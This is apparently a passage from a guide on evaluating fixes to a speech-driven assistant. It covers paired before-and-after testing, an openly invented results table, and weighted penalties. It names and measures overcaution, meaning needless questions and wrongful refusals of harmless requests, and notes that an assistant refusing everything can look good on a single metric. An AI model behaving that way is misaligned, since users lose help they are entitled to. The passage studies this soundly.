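A team should test a repair by running the old and new assistants on the same requests, as in the paired transcript test. The requests must not have been used to design or tune the repair, and should preferably come from new speakers. They must also include some that the old assistant handled well. Testing only past failures would repeat the mistake behind the 21.71 percent figure, because none of those requests could come out worse.

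Testers should run each request through the assistant with and without the repair, first using the recognizer's transcript and then the reference transcript. The runs on the recognizer's transcript show whether the repair helps with recognition errors, and those on the reference transcript show whether it harms requests that the recognizer gets right. If the assistant can ask questions, the tester also needs a real or simulated user to answer them. For tasks with several steps, a procedure such as TRACE can score the whole conversation.

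The results should report three kinds of failure together:

- **Wrong actions:** the assistant did or said something that the user hadn't asked for.
- **Needless questions:** it asked although its first interpretation was right.
- **Wrongful refusals:** it blocked or ignored a harmless request that it could have served.

Reporting only one of these makes it easy to produce a good result. An assistant that asks about everything takes few wrong actions, and one that refuses everything takes none. Here are invented results for 1,000 requests before and after a repair that makes an assistant more cautious:

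| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right action at once | 905 | 858 |
| Useful question | 15 | 47 |
| Needless question | 15 | 60 |
| Wrongful refusal | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong action | 60 | 20 |

Wrong actions fall by two-thirds, but needless questions quadruple and wrongful refusals triple. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each outcome is. Suppose a question carries a penalty of 1, a refusal 3 and a wrong action 10, and every useful question leads to the right action. The total penalty then falls from 645 to 352. If a wrong action carries a penalty of only 2, as with the lamp, the total rises from 165 to 192. The team could then use the cautious version for purchases and messages and keep the old behavior for lights.

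The fall in wrong actions also needs a margin of error. If the repair fixed 45 of the wrong actions and caused 5 new ones, the net fall is 4 percentage points, with a margin of about 1.4 points either way under the formula for paired tests. That is precise enough for common errors, but offensive replies are so rare that measuring a change in them takes a much larger test.

The team should repeat the test whenever the recognizer changes, even if the rest of the assistant stays the same. A new recognizer makes different mistakes and may assign different confidence scores. A classifier trained on the old mistakes can lose its advantage, and a threshold that used to make the assistant ask a question before one purchase in 20 may make it ask before one in five, or almost never.
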